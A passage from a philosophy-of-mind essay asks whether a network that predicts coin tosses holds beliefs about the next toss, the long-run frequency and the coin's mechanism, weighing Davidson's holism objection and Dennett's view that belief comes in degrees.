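A posterior over the coin's bias and a coherent predictive rule each determine the probability that more than a quarter of all tosses will land heads in the long run, and both give 0.132. A one-step prediction doesn't determine this probability, because many posteriors share the mean 0.176.

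Finally, suppose heads are rare either because the coin is bent or because the person tossing it has learned to control how it lands. If the two explanations start out equally probable and predict the same results from this person, they stay equally probable, like the two models of exercise and mood. But they predict different results if someone else tosses the coin. A bent coin would still land heads with probability 0.176, while an ordinary coin would go back to 0.5. With both explanations at 1/2, the probability of heads on a newcomer's first toss is 0.338. A system can have an opinion about whether the coin is bent only if it has a distribution over the explanations or makes predictions about changes such as a new person tossing the coin.

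On this view, each of the two arguments is right about some propositions. A network's predictions are enough for it to have a belief about the next toss and, if they are coherent, about the long-run frequency. A rule that covers only one person's tosses is not enough for a belief about the mechanism, whatever else the network gets right.

The best objection to the middle position is that nothing can have one belief without having others. Donald Davidson, whom Herrmann and Levinstein cite in support of their coherence condition, held this view. To believe that a coin will probably land tails, one arguably has to know that coins have two sides, that the same coin will be there for the next toss, and that earlier tosses bear on later ones. The middle position seems to attribute beliefs to far too many things. Under it, a program that always prints 0.176, or a sticker with that number written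 on it, would count as believing that toss 33 will probably be tails.

The middle position specifies what an opinion must settle, but a system has to meet other conditions before it has an opinion. The sticker fails them because it doesn't change when a toss lands heads, and nothing it "predicts" fits with anything else. We can require a system to respond properly to evidence, and let the kind of evidence depend on the proposition. Other tosses are most of the relevant evidence about the next toss and the long-run frequency. Evidence about the mechanism includes what happens when a different person tosses the coin, or when someone lays it on a flat table.

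This reply gives up a sharp boundary. A coin predictor responds to tosses but has no knowledge of coins, and a defender of Davidson could still say that its 0.176 isn't about a coin. Dennett would agree that it is hardly about a coin in particular, but he treats the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree. If he is right, the recurrent predictor has a thin belief about a frequency, which could equally be that of red balls in an urn, and no belief about whether anything is bent.
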